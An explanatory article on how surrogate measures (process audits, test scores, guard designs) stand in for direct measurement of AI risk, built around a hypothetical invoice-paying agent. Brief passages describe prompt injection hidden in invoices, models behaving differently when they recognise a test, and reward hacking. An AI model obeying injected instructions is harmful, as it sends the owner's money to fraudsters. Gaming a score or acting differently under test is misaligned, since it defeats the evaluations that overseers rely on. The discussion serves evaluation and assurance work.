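# Surrogate measures of AI trustworthiness: process adherence, tests and design patterns

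## Why AI risk is hard to measure directly

A surrogate measure of AI trustworthiness is an observable fact about an AI system, or about how its developer built it, that people use in place of a direct estimate of how often the system does harm. Developers, auditors and regulators rely on surrogate measures because nobody has a direct estimate for most AI systems. They infer how a system will behave in use from whether its developer followed good engineering practice, how it performed on tests, and whether its design keeps an unreliable part from doing damage. Engineers used this approach long before AI. By the early 1990s, the people who certify aircraft and nuclear plants had encountered the limits of direct measurement with ordinary software, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

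A hypothetical company gives an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions with little human supervision) the job of paying its suppliers. The agent opens invoices that arrive by email, compares each one with the company's orders, and sends the money. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong account, for the wrong amount, twice, or for goods that nobody ordered. The owner requires fewer than 1 wrong payment in 100,000. The agent handles 1,000 invoices a day. These figures are illustrative.

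The owner cares about wrong payments, so the outcome is whether a wrong payment occurs. The agent's failure rate is the probability that it fails on one task drawn at random from its real use. A direct measure estimates the quantity of interest, here that failure rate. A surrogate measure is easier to observe, replaces the direct measure, and is meant to predict the outcome. Examples include the agent's score on a set of sample invoices and a certificate that its vendor follows a security standard. These surrogates fall into three families.

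Process adherence is how closely a developer followed a stated set of engineering or safety practices. For the invoice agent, an auditor might ask whether the vendor listed the ways a payment could go wrong before building anything, whether a second engineer reviews each change to the payment code, and how the vendor chose the data it used to train the underlying model. None of these checks involves watching the agent pay an invoice. The reasoning is that careful work leaves fewer faults, and an auditor can check the work from documents and interviews even when the faults are hidden.

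A test measures the behavior of the system itself, under conditions that the tester picks. The vendor might collect 2,000 old invoices, mix in some forged ones, and report the share that the agent handled correctly. Whether a test is a surrogate depends on where its tasks come from. If the owner takes a random sample of the agent's actual work and checks every result, the test directly measures the failure rate. A score on a collection that somebody assembled is a surrogate, because it predicts the failure rate only to the extent that the collection resembles the agent's actual work.

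A design pattern is a reusable way of arranging a system's parts, used here to make the whole more trustworthy than its weakest part. The owner could let the agent only propose payments, and have a short conventional program release the money if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount matches an order. This program is a guard, a simple component that passes, blocks or replaces the output of a more complex one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favours such arrangements because engineers can understand a simple guard almost completely, which it considers infeasible for a large learned model. The evidence for trustworthiness here is a structural argument that certain mistakes by the agent cannot become wrong payments, however often it makes them.

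### What a clean record is worth

Before using any surrogate measure, the owner could try the agent out and count its failures, but finding none would prove little.

Suppose the agent has a true failure rate *p*, and each payment is an independent random draw from its real work. One payment goes right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* payments in a row go right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now the owner watches *n* payments and finds nothing wrong. A high failure rate would make such a run unlikely, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the run would happen only 5% of the time:

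(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, and gave it as valid for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has treated 60 patients without such a complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is at most 5%.

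For the invoice agent, 3/*n* must fall to 1/100,000, which requires 300,000 clean payments (299,572 by the exact formula). At 1,000 payments a day, that would take 300 days.

| Failure rate the owner will tolerate | Clean payments needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |
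| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 8 years |

These are best cases, since they assume that the agent makes no wrong payments during the trial. If it makes one, the requirement rises from 300,000 payments to about 474,000, by the same kind of calculation. Even an agent with a true error rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the owner asks for, has about a one in four chance of making at least one wrong payment in 300,000.

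Somebody also has to check whether each payment was right, which takes 15,000 hours for 300,000 payments at three minutes each. If the checkers catch only four of every five wrong payments, the owner needs 375,000 clean results to support the same claim. Earlier evidence can shorten the trial, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for zero-failure records in general, but the owner then has to defend that evidence too.

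### Aviation's billion hours

The same problem is far more severe in civil aviation, where critical systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to verify a failure rate of that order by running the software and waiting. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, about 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. A test that stops at one failure is also statistically weak, so a respectable test would need more failures.

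Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as an observer's degree of belief and revises it as data come in. Their observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the software run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another *s* hours is then *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. So an observer who wants even odds that the software will run for another billion hours without failure must first see it run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years. The rule of three, which works at 95% confidence, would require three times as long.

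In the invoice example, after 300,000 clean payments the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Under their formula, though, the chance that the next 300,000 payments will all be right is still only about one half.

The billion-hour figure comes from multiplying a small risk by a large exposure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. AI products have large exposures too. If 1,000 companies each used the invoice agent for 1,000 payments a day, and it exactly met the owner's target, it would send ten wrong payments a day in total.

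Regulators could not wait 114,000 years for test results, so they relied on surrogates. The avionics guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical requirements for software errors, on the ground that no available method yields a trustworthy number. They call for good practice and documentation instead, which makes process adherence the surrogate. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Under the British nuclear industry's guidelines, an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developer claimed. This limit pushed designers towards separate and redundant safety mechanisms, a design pattern that served as the surrogate.

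Butler and Finelli acknowledge that their argument is weaker for systems that process inputs slowly, and an invoice agent is much slower than a flight computer. A flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second, so it has an enormous number of chances to fail in a billion hours of flight. A system that handles one input a day has very few. They calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing the slow system against the same one-in-a-billion mission requirement would take 1.32 years. Judged by testing time alone, the invoice agent is easier still to test, because its vendor could run 300,000 simulated invoices in parallel over a weekend.

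Butler and Finelli did not think this helped testers much, because judging each answer often takes much longer than producing it. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts now concerned the test harness (the simulated surroundings in which the software runs) and the oracle (whatever decides that an answer is correct). For AI systems, doubts like these make up most of the problem, and running more tests does not settle them.

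### What more testing leaves untouched

The rule of three holds only if the tasks are drawn at random from real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a software product's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to carry an estimate from one environment to another. Engineers in other fields can get around this by testing under overload, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. This doesn't work for software, whose failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. If the owner of the invoice agent buys a subsidiary in Brazil and invoices start to arrive in Portuguese with unfamiliar tax lines, the 300,000 clean payments at home are weak evidence of how well the agent will handle this growing part of its work. Laboratory tests of AI have a further problem,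 because some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Direct measurement can sometimes work. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial experience in which testers chose cases that matched operational use, and their predictions proved accurate in later operation. But this only works if someone knows how the system will be used and that use doesn't change.

Some people will also try to make the agent fail. A fraudster can write instructions into an invoice, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the money elsewhere. This is called prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in data it reads as if they came from its user. A random sample from a quiet year contains no such invoices, so it gives no information about them. Suppose a fraudster then starts sending ten a day, and one in twenty works. The agent now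 makes a wrong payment every other day, or 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the owner's limit, though nothing about the agent has changed. The fraudster will also drop the versions that fail and repeat the one that works. Under attack, the failure rate therefore depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the agent, and no count from before the attack can include that. Scherlis (2025), in *Promises, Promises*, a talk on AI and certification, lists adversaries among the difficulties of modelling cyber risk and adds "abundant attack surfaces" for AI, meaning many places where an attacker can get in.

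Counting failures also requires agreement on what a failure is. Butler and Finelli could take this for granted, since in their field software is correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, a written statement of what it must do. In conventional assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any part of the program that does not derive from the requirements does no harm. A trained model's behaviour instead develops by experiment, from examples, and often nobody has written down the correct response to every case. Some of the agent's errors are plain, such as paying an invoice twice. Other cases are a matter of judgment, such as whether to pay in full for a delivery that came two boxes short, or whether to accept a new bank account number from a supplier of ten years'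 standing. If two competent accountants disagree about 1 payment in 1,000, their disagreements are a hundred times more common than the failures the owner is trying to count, and the measured rate will depend mostly on whose opinion the owner adopts. Honest disagreement is surely more common still for systems that give medical advice or write software.

Even a well-defined count takes time to accumulate, and the system must not change in the meantime. Littlewood and Strigini point out that any repair may have introduced a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure that it caused. They report data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault barely improves reliability, and the repair may introduce a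 new one, so eventually another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to raise it.

Retraining changes an AI model more drastically than a patch changes a program. It can alter a very large number of internal settings at once, and the owner usually cannot show that payments are unaffected. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, no version of the invoice agent reaches its 300th day. The owner can carry over some trust from the old version to the new one, but only by assuming that the two are alike, which the payment record does not establish.

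For severe, rare harms, the owner might look to other people's records, as insurers do. Actuaries can price the risk of driving because Americans have so many accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby put US road deaths at about 35,000 a year, or a little over ten per billion miles. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents that empty a company's account, and some feared harms have not happened so far. Scherlis lists actuarial risk among the traditional models that are inadequate here, and names hidden correlations as one of the difficulties. That seems right for AI in particular, because insurance works by pooling losses that happen separately, and one model used at thousands of companies may fail at all of them in the same week for the same reason.

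A developer's record with earlier products also provides limited evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a favourable case in which a development method has succeeded in all *n* attempts and each new project is an independent trial of it. An observer who starts with no opinion should then put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini think even these assumptions are optimistic, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

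### What NIST asks organisations to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the main American guidance on AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework, along with a playbook of suggested actions. Entry 3.2 of *Measure*, the part of the playbook on measurement, covers risks that current techniques cannot readily assess or that have no metric yet. NIST asks organisations to consider ways of tracking these risks over time, such as a route for people to seek redress when the system gets something wrong, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults), research with users, and consultation with the communities that the system affects. Organisations should also name the people responsible for the tracking.

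Under Measure 1.1, NIST asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document, with a justification, those they will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 2.2, on evaluations with human subjects, it acknowledges that evaluations reflecting the full range of a system's operation are often difficult and sometimes impossible to run. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the playbook after that.

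For the invoice agent this would mean a telephone number for suppliers whose payments go missing, a reward for anyone who can trick the agent in a controlled setting, and a written admission that the company does not know how often injected instructions succeed. All three are worth having, and the admission may be the most useful because it keeps people from assuming that an unknown rate is zero. Most of these measures, however, reveal problems only after the agent is in use. In the same entry, NIST also asks organisations making go/no-go decisions about later versions to determine and document how often difficult-to-measure risks occur. For the risks the entry covers, that rate is often unknown, and NIST does not explain there how to obtain it. In practice the owner will have to use surrogates instead.

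### The case for measuring anyway

Some researchers think that the field gives up on quantitative measurement too early. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, noted that proposals for managing AI risk at the time were mostly qualitative and consisted of steps to follow and document. They wanted regulators and buyers to measure the finished model as well. They observe that a home inspector can assess a house without knowing much about how it was built, and that American law limits a refrigerator's energy use in kilowatt hours per year. This approach suits a buyer whose vendor will not explain how it made the model, and at a minimum it requires only the ability to send the model inputs and examine its outputs.

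The three IBM researchers say metrics already exist for accuracy (including the model's uncertainty), fairness, privacy, resistance to attack, and explainability, though they see a need for better explainability metrics. They also say a good metric should give the same result when nothing has changed, measure what it is meant to measure, and improve when the model does. A difference between two models' scores should correspond to a real difference in risk, and the metric should work across different types of model.

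They acknowledge that fairness alone has more than 70 metrics, that a summary score can hide what matters most, and that any metric is at best a proxy for the characteristic of interest. Much of what they propose to measure is therefore itself a surrogate. For example, a score for resistance to a library of known attacks is useful, but it doesn't measure the rate at which fraudsters will succeed. Their argument gives good reason to quantify surrogates and to check a developer's account of its own care against the product, but less reason to think that anyone can measure rare and severe harm directly.

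In safety engineering, Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who rely on compliance as a surrogate may miss chances to measure reliability and reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) share this worry. They found others citing arguments like theirs to justify certifying aircraft software without quantifying its reliability. They rejected that use of their work and denied having set one numerical limit for all software. The reliability that developers can feasibly claim depends on the system and on how much evidence they can realistically collect. Littlewood and Strigini consider it "a benefit, not a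 defect" if a probabilistic argument shows that people have limited grounds for confidence before deployment.

Direct measurement does work in many cases. Some complex software has run in enough copies to demonstrate excellent reliability. Littlewood and Strigini's example is the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Most AI products operate at more modest levels of reliability, which take little use to measure. Suppose the invoice agent misreads the total on 1 invoice in 200 and a clerk notices each time. After 20 days and 20,000 invoices, the owner has seen about 100 such errors and can put the rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.6%. A certificate or test score would not give the owner a better measure of misread totals than that count.

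A surrogate is unnecessary when failures are frequent enough to count in the time available, somebody can recognise them easily, and the conditions of the count match the conditions of use. The loss from each failure during the count must also be bearable, but the owner can often arrange that. For example, the agent might only draft payments for the first month while clerks go on paying invoices as before, and the owner compares the two. If the comparison finds no wrong drafts in 30,000, the owner has a direct upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate for the company's real invoices, for the cost of the clerks' ordinary work. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would take nine more months without an error, with the model unchanged.

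## How a surrogate measure is validated

If the owner of the invoice agent cannot wait for a count of wrong payments, they need a surrogate measure and evidence that it predicts wrong payments. Medicine has the most developed theory of how to show this. Researchers test a heart drug to find out whether patients live longer, but deaths accumulate slowly, so they often measure blood pressure or heart rhythm instead. They call the quicker measure a surrogate endpoint and the outcome they care about the true endpoint. A trial that uses a surrogate endpoint can be smaller or shorter, and some trials are feasible only with one.

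### Prentice's criteria

In the 1980s many researchers accepted a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, also required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. If a surrogate meets this requirement and a trial finds that a drug changes it, doctors can conclude that the drug changes the outcome too.

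To turn this definition into something that a researcher can check, let *Z* be the treatment a patient receives (the new drug or a placebo), *S* the surrogate and *T* the outcome. Write f(*T* | *Z*) for the distribution of outcomes among patients whose treatment is known. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out the criteria as four conditions:

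- f(*S* | *Z*) ≠ f(*S*): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- f(*T* | *Z*) ≠ f(*T*): the treatment affects the outcome.
- f(*T* | *S*) ≠ f(*T*): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
- f(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = f(*T* | *S*): for anyone who knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The last condition, which is the most demanding, requires all of the treatment's effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. If two patients have the same blood pressure, and only one of them reached it with a pill, both must face the same risk of a heart attack. If the pill also damages the heart in a way that doesn't affect blood pressure, their risks differ and blood pressure is not a valid surrogate for that pill.

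A measure is therefore a valid surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure readings, which may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but are unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might work for comparing educational programmes meant to reduce lung cancer, but would be useless for comparing pills meant to do so.

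Even for one kind of treatment, a good surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer to compare screening programmes. The category has to be wide enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, yet narrow enough that, once a woman has such a diagnosis, her earlier screening no longer affects her risk of dying from it. Because these requirements compete, Prentice thought that researchers would need biological arguments as well as data to defend any definition.

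He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate measures. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial had produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between its two groups, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

A surrogate can also appear to meet the criteria because a trial has too few patients to detect the treatment effect that remains after allowing for the surrogate. Other statisticians therefore tried to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues calculated this proportion for two ovarian cancer trials and got 134%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%, which is hard to interpret as a proportion. The criteria also require a clear treatment effect on the outcome, but a researcher who has shown that effect no longer needs the surrogate.

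### The CAST trial

Extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are a risk factor for sudden death in heart attack survivors. Several drugs suppress these beats. It was plausible that suppressing them would prevent deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this.

The trial's design favoured the surrogate because the main comparison included only patients whose surrogate had already improved on treatment. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and measured the effect with a portable heart monitor. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo.

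After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The relative increase was even larger for the events the drugs were supposed to prevent, with 33 deaths from disturbed heart rhythm or survived cardiac arrests on the drugs and 9 on the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

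CAST met most of Prentice's conditions. The drugs reduced extra beats and affected survival, and extra beats predicted death in heart attack survivors. But among patients with few extra beats, the risk of death still depended heavily on whether a drug had suppressed them. The drugs must have harmed patients in a way that counting extra beats could not detect. A doctor who looked only at the heart monitor would have judged the treatment a success in three out of four patients.

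### Evidence from many trials

The extra heartbeats told doctors which patients were in danger, but not what would happen if doctors suppressed the beats. Cancer research has a similar case. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer. Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on shrinkage predicted its effect on survival very poorly. One possible explanation is that patients with milder disease both respond better and live longer, whatever the drug.

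Even a strong correlation across patients cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews how health agencies treat surrogates and quotes British guidance that patient-level association alone is not sufficient, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

In *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) proposed two measures for validating a surrogate. The first is how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients on the same treatment. The second is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. A single trial gives only one such ratio, so a researcher who uses it to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome has to assume that the ratio will be the same for that drug.

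Two years later Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues extended the method to many trials, which lets researchers check that assumption. For each trial *i* they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α*ᵢ*, and its effect on the outcome, β*ᵢ*. They then fit a line across the trials that predicts β from α. When a new trial has measured only the surrogate, researchers can use the line to estimate the likely effect on the outcome. The relationship deserves more confidence if it holds across trials with different patients, designs and doses.

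The 2008 analysis applied this to colorectal cancer. In early disease the surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and the outcome was overall survival. The data covered 10,255 patients in ten trials. Each treatment effect was a hazard ratio (HR), the rate of events on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one, so that 0.8 means a 20% lower rate. The fitted line was

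log HR(survival) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log HR(disease-free survival)

and the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.94. Some of the agreement is built in, because a death counts as an event on both sides.

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) introduced a more practical number than the correlation, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict any effect on the outcome. Even a correlation of 0.94 does not show how much a new drug must improve the surrogate. Researchers find the threshold by drawing 95% prediction limits around the line that relates the two effects and seeing where the limits exclude zero benefit. In early colorectal cancer the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a new treatment would have to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% before anyone could predict that it would lengthen lives. Because the new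 trial's estimate will also be uncertain, the whole confidence interval for its hazard ratio should lie below 0.93.

The same analysis of ten trials in advanced disease gave much less stable results. Here the surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died. The correlation was 0.99 across all ten trials but fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed one 150-patient trial that showed extreme benefits. Removing it also raised the required improvement in the surrogate from 14% to 23%. They found no defect in that trial, so they had no good reason to exclude it. They concluded that a sound validation needs trials of several treatments that differ in how well they work, which they admitted "sets the bar for an effective validation very high". They also warned that the relationship came from trials of conventional chemotherapy and might not hold for newer biological drugs,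 which act differently.

### Proxy metrics in software experiments

Technology companies have an advantage over medicine in validating surrogate measures, because they run randomised experiments constantly. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed product to a random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old version. The company usually cares about a slow outcome, such as whether people are still using the product months later, but decides using faster measures called proxy metrics. It can check these metrics against its archive of past tests.

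Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 past A/B tests of an industrial recommendation system. They defined the quality of a proxy as the correlation between the effect that the experimenter sees on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = *r* / √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured proxy effect within an experiment, and signal is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments. If a proxy has *r* = 0.8 but its noise is three times its signal, the square root is √(1 + 3) = 2, and the quality is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4.

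Noise also shrinks as an experiment grows, so in a large experiment the company should favour a proxy that is closely aligned with the outcome, even if it is noisy. A steadier but less aligned proxy does better in a small experiment.

The data clearly showed a trade-off between how often a proxy detected an effect and how often it agreed with the long-term outcome. Of three proxies chosen by hand, one usually agreed with the outcome but showed a statistically significant effect in only about 6% of the tests. Another showed a significant effect in 37% of the tests but agreed with the outcome much less often. A weighted mixture of proxies, adjusted to the size of each test, had higher quality than any of the three.

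Tripuraneni and colleagues also faced a problem much like the one in the tumour trials. For many of their proxies, the noise in the proxy had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. If the group given the new version happens to contain keener users, every measure of engagement goes up, even if the new version has no effect. An analyst who simply correlates the measured effects will therefore overrate the proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates how much of the variation is due to chance and removes it.

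The best mixture had a quality of 0.302. Under the model's assumptions, a correlation of that size means that the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That can still be very useful to a company that makes hundreds of small, reversible decisions, but it would be weak evidence for a single decision that could empty a bank account.

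The method also assumes that the next experiment comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They found no significant evidence against it when they tested it on their own archive, but they caution that the method may work poorly where conditions keep changing.

### Ten changes to the invoice agent

The owner of the invoice agent could build a small archive of the same kind during a pilot in which the agent only drafts payments. As an illustration, suppose the first version scores 70% on the vendor's test of 2,000 old invoices, many of them difficult or forged, and drafts 100 wrong payments per 10,000 real invoices. The vendor then tries ten changes. Each time, the old and new versions both draft payments for the same 20,000 real invoices, and clerks determine the correct payments.

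| Change to the agent | Change in test score (percentage points) | Change in wrong payments per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, cheaper model | −2 | +5 |
| Shorter instructions | −1 | +6 |
| List of approved suppliers in the prompt | 0 | −3 |
| Reworded instructions | +1 | +2 |
| Reminder to look for duplicates | +1 | −7 |
| Better reading of scanned pages | +2 | −7 |
| Second look at every total | +3 | −11 |
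| Extra training on old invoices | +4 | −7 |
| Worked examples of past disputes | +5 | −16 |
| Larger model | +7 | −22 |

A straight line fitted to the ten data points has a slope of −3, so one more point on the test goes with about three fewer wrong payments per 10,000. The line passes through zero and accounts for 87% of the variation. Individual changes do not always follow this trend. For example, rewording the instructions raised the score but made the payments slightly worse.

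Suppose the vendor has adopted the seven changes that reduced wrong payments, and that their effects add up. The agent now scores 92% and drafts 27 wrong payments per 10,000. An eleventh change raises the score to 96%. The line predicts 12 fewer wrong payments per 10,000, with a 95% prediction interval from about 4 fewer to 20 fewer. For a gain of 2 points, the interval would run from 14 fewer to 2 more, so the owner could not be confident of any improvement. The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain for which the interval excludes zero, is about 2.7 points. It would be about 3.2 if the fit excluded the larger model, which lies furthest out on the line.

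The score is noisy too. On 2,000 invoices, a gain from 92% to 96% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent, so the true gain might be only 2.5 points, which is below the threshold. The owner should ask for a larger test before relying on this one.

If the score rose from 92% to a perfect 100%, the line would predict 24 fewer wrong payments per 10,000, leaving 3. That is still thirty times the owner's limit of 1 in 100,000. The test could not measure any improvement beyond that, and the remaining errors may be of a kind it never included. The ten changes were all adjustments to how the agent reads and checks invoices, so they don't support predictions about a different sort of change, such as letting the agent edit suppliers' bank details.

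### Marks of a good developer

Most evidence about AI developers is much weaker than the evidence in this table, because it compares developers with one another. Suppose a buyer finds that, among thirty vendors, those with a written incident plan have fewer incidents. The plan may prevent incidents, or well-funded vendors with experienced engineers may both write plans and make fewer mistakes, in which case the plan is only a sign of a good vendor.

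Whether a plan reduces incidents or is only a mark of good vendors matters more for some decisions than for others. A buyer choosing a vendor can use a mark of good vendors, whatever the reason it works. A regulator who makes every vendor write a plan needs the plan itself to reduce incidents, because careless vendors will now write one too. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues make a parallel distinction in medicine. An association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients is useful for managing those patients, while an association between a treatment's effects on the two is useful for predicting what a treatment will achieve. Most studies of software process and defects compare projects or organisations, which is a reason to ask whether the process itself reduced the defects.

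Researchers at Stanford tested whether changes in training that improve one measure of a model's reliability also improve others. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they studied more than 500 image-recognition models using five measures, including accuracy on slightly unfamiliar data and resistance to images altered by an adversary. Almost every change improved one measure and left the others roughly unchanged. The researchers infer that unmeasured properties, such as performance in real use, might not improve either. The most promising exception was pre-training, in which a model learns from a large general collection of data before it learns a specific task. It improved reliability on all their measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

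Until somebody checks whether other measures also changed, a developer that raises a reliability score has shown only that it can raise that score. Based on these results, a gain from pre-training deserves more credit than an equal gain from a technique aimed at that one measure.

### Optimisation and Goodhart's law

A surrogate can also become invalid after it has been validated, for example because people start trying to raise the score. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. People now use Goodhart's law to mean that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people or systems optimise for it.

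A score can overstate an improvement without any dishonesty. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent tests 50 new versions that are all exactly as good as the current one, and releases the version with the highest score. On 2,000 invoices, that version will score about 1.4 points higher than the current one on average, purely by chance. Using the line that relates scores to wrong payments, the owner would expect about four fewer wrong payments per 10,000, but the rate would not change.

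The vendor could also train the agent on the test invoices. The score could then rise to 100% while the agent learns nothing about next week's invoices. In Prentice's terms, training on the test is a new treatment that affects the surrogate without affecting the outcome. The ten changes in the table cannot reveal this problem, because none of them affected the score that way. An AI model can also find a way to raise its score without improving the outcome, even if its developer didn't intend it. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training.

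Optimisation degrades a surrogate more slowly when the only practical way to raise the score is to do the real task better. A test that draws fresh invoices from the owner's own mail every month comes closer to this than a fixed set of 2,000 that the vendor keeps on file.

### A change in the hazard

A surrogate can fail even when nobody optimises it, if the danger that matters is no longer the one it tracks. The standard example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, many of them contractors working in temporary trailers close to the unit.

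Managers had been watching the refinery's personal injury rate, which was low and improving. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that relying on this rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. In 2007, a separate panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker similarly found that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety at its American refineries.

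The injury rate was a reasonable measure of the injuries it counted, which at an industrial site are mostly things like falls, cuts and strains. Managers can reduce these with protective equipment and careful habits. Explosions come from failed instruments, neglected maintenance and poor operating procedures, which protective equipment and careful habits do little to prevent. Better habits therefore lowered the injury rate but left the chance of an explosion about the same. Because explosions are so rare, years could pass before anyone noticed that a lower injury rate did not mean a lower risk of explosion.

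Goodhart's law probably applied at Texas City too, since the Board found that the site's safety campaigns and rewards focused on personal safety. But even an honestly reported injury rate that nobody had tried to improve would have been a poor guide to the risk of explosions.

The same problem can arise with an AI agent. Suppose the owner tracks misread totals, and the vendor cuts them from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. The owner's worst losses would come from fraudsters using prompt injection, and the agent's resistance to that may not have changed. It could even be worse if the agent now reads a fraudster's faint text that it used to miss.

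### Four checks on a surrogate

These cases suggest four things to ask about any surrogate that a developer offers as evidence of trustworthiness.

Validating a surrogate includes checking whether a credible mechanism connects it to the outcome, and whether that mechanism covers the kind of harm in question. The injury rate at Texas City fails this check because nobody could have explained how fewer sprained ankles would keep a tower from overflowing. A credible mechanism is not enough, since the surrogate in CAST had one and still failed. But considering the mechanism is the easiest way to reject a bad surrogate, and it may be the only check available for harms that have not happened yet.

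One check is association, meaning whether systems or developers that do better on the surrogate have fewer failures. This requires records of both surrogate results and failures, which AI developers often lack. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing test results from before release with what monitoring finds afterwards, and then revising the tests. For instance, if users misunderstand and misapply code that works, a later test can score how readable the code is.

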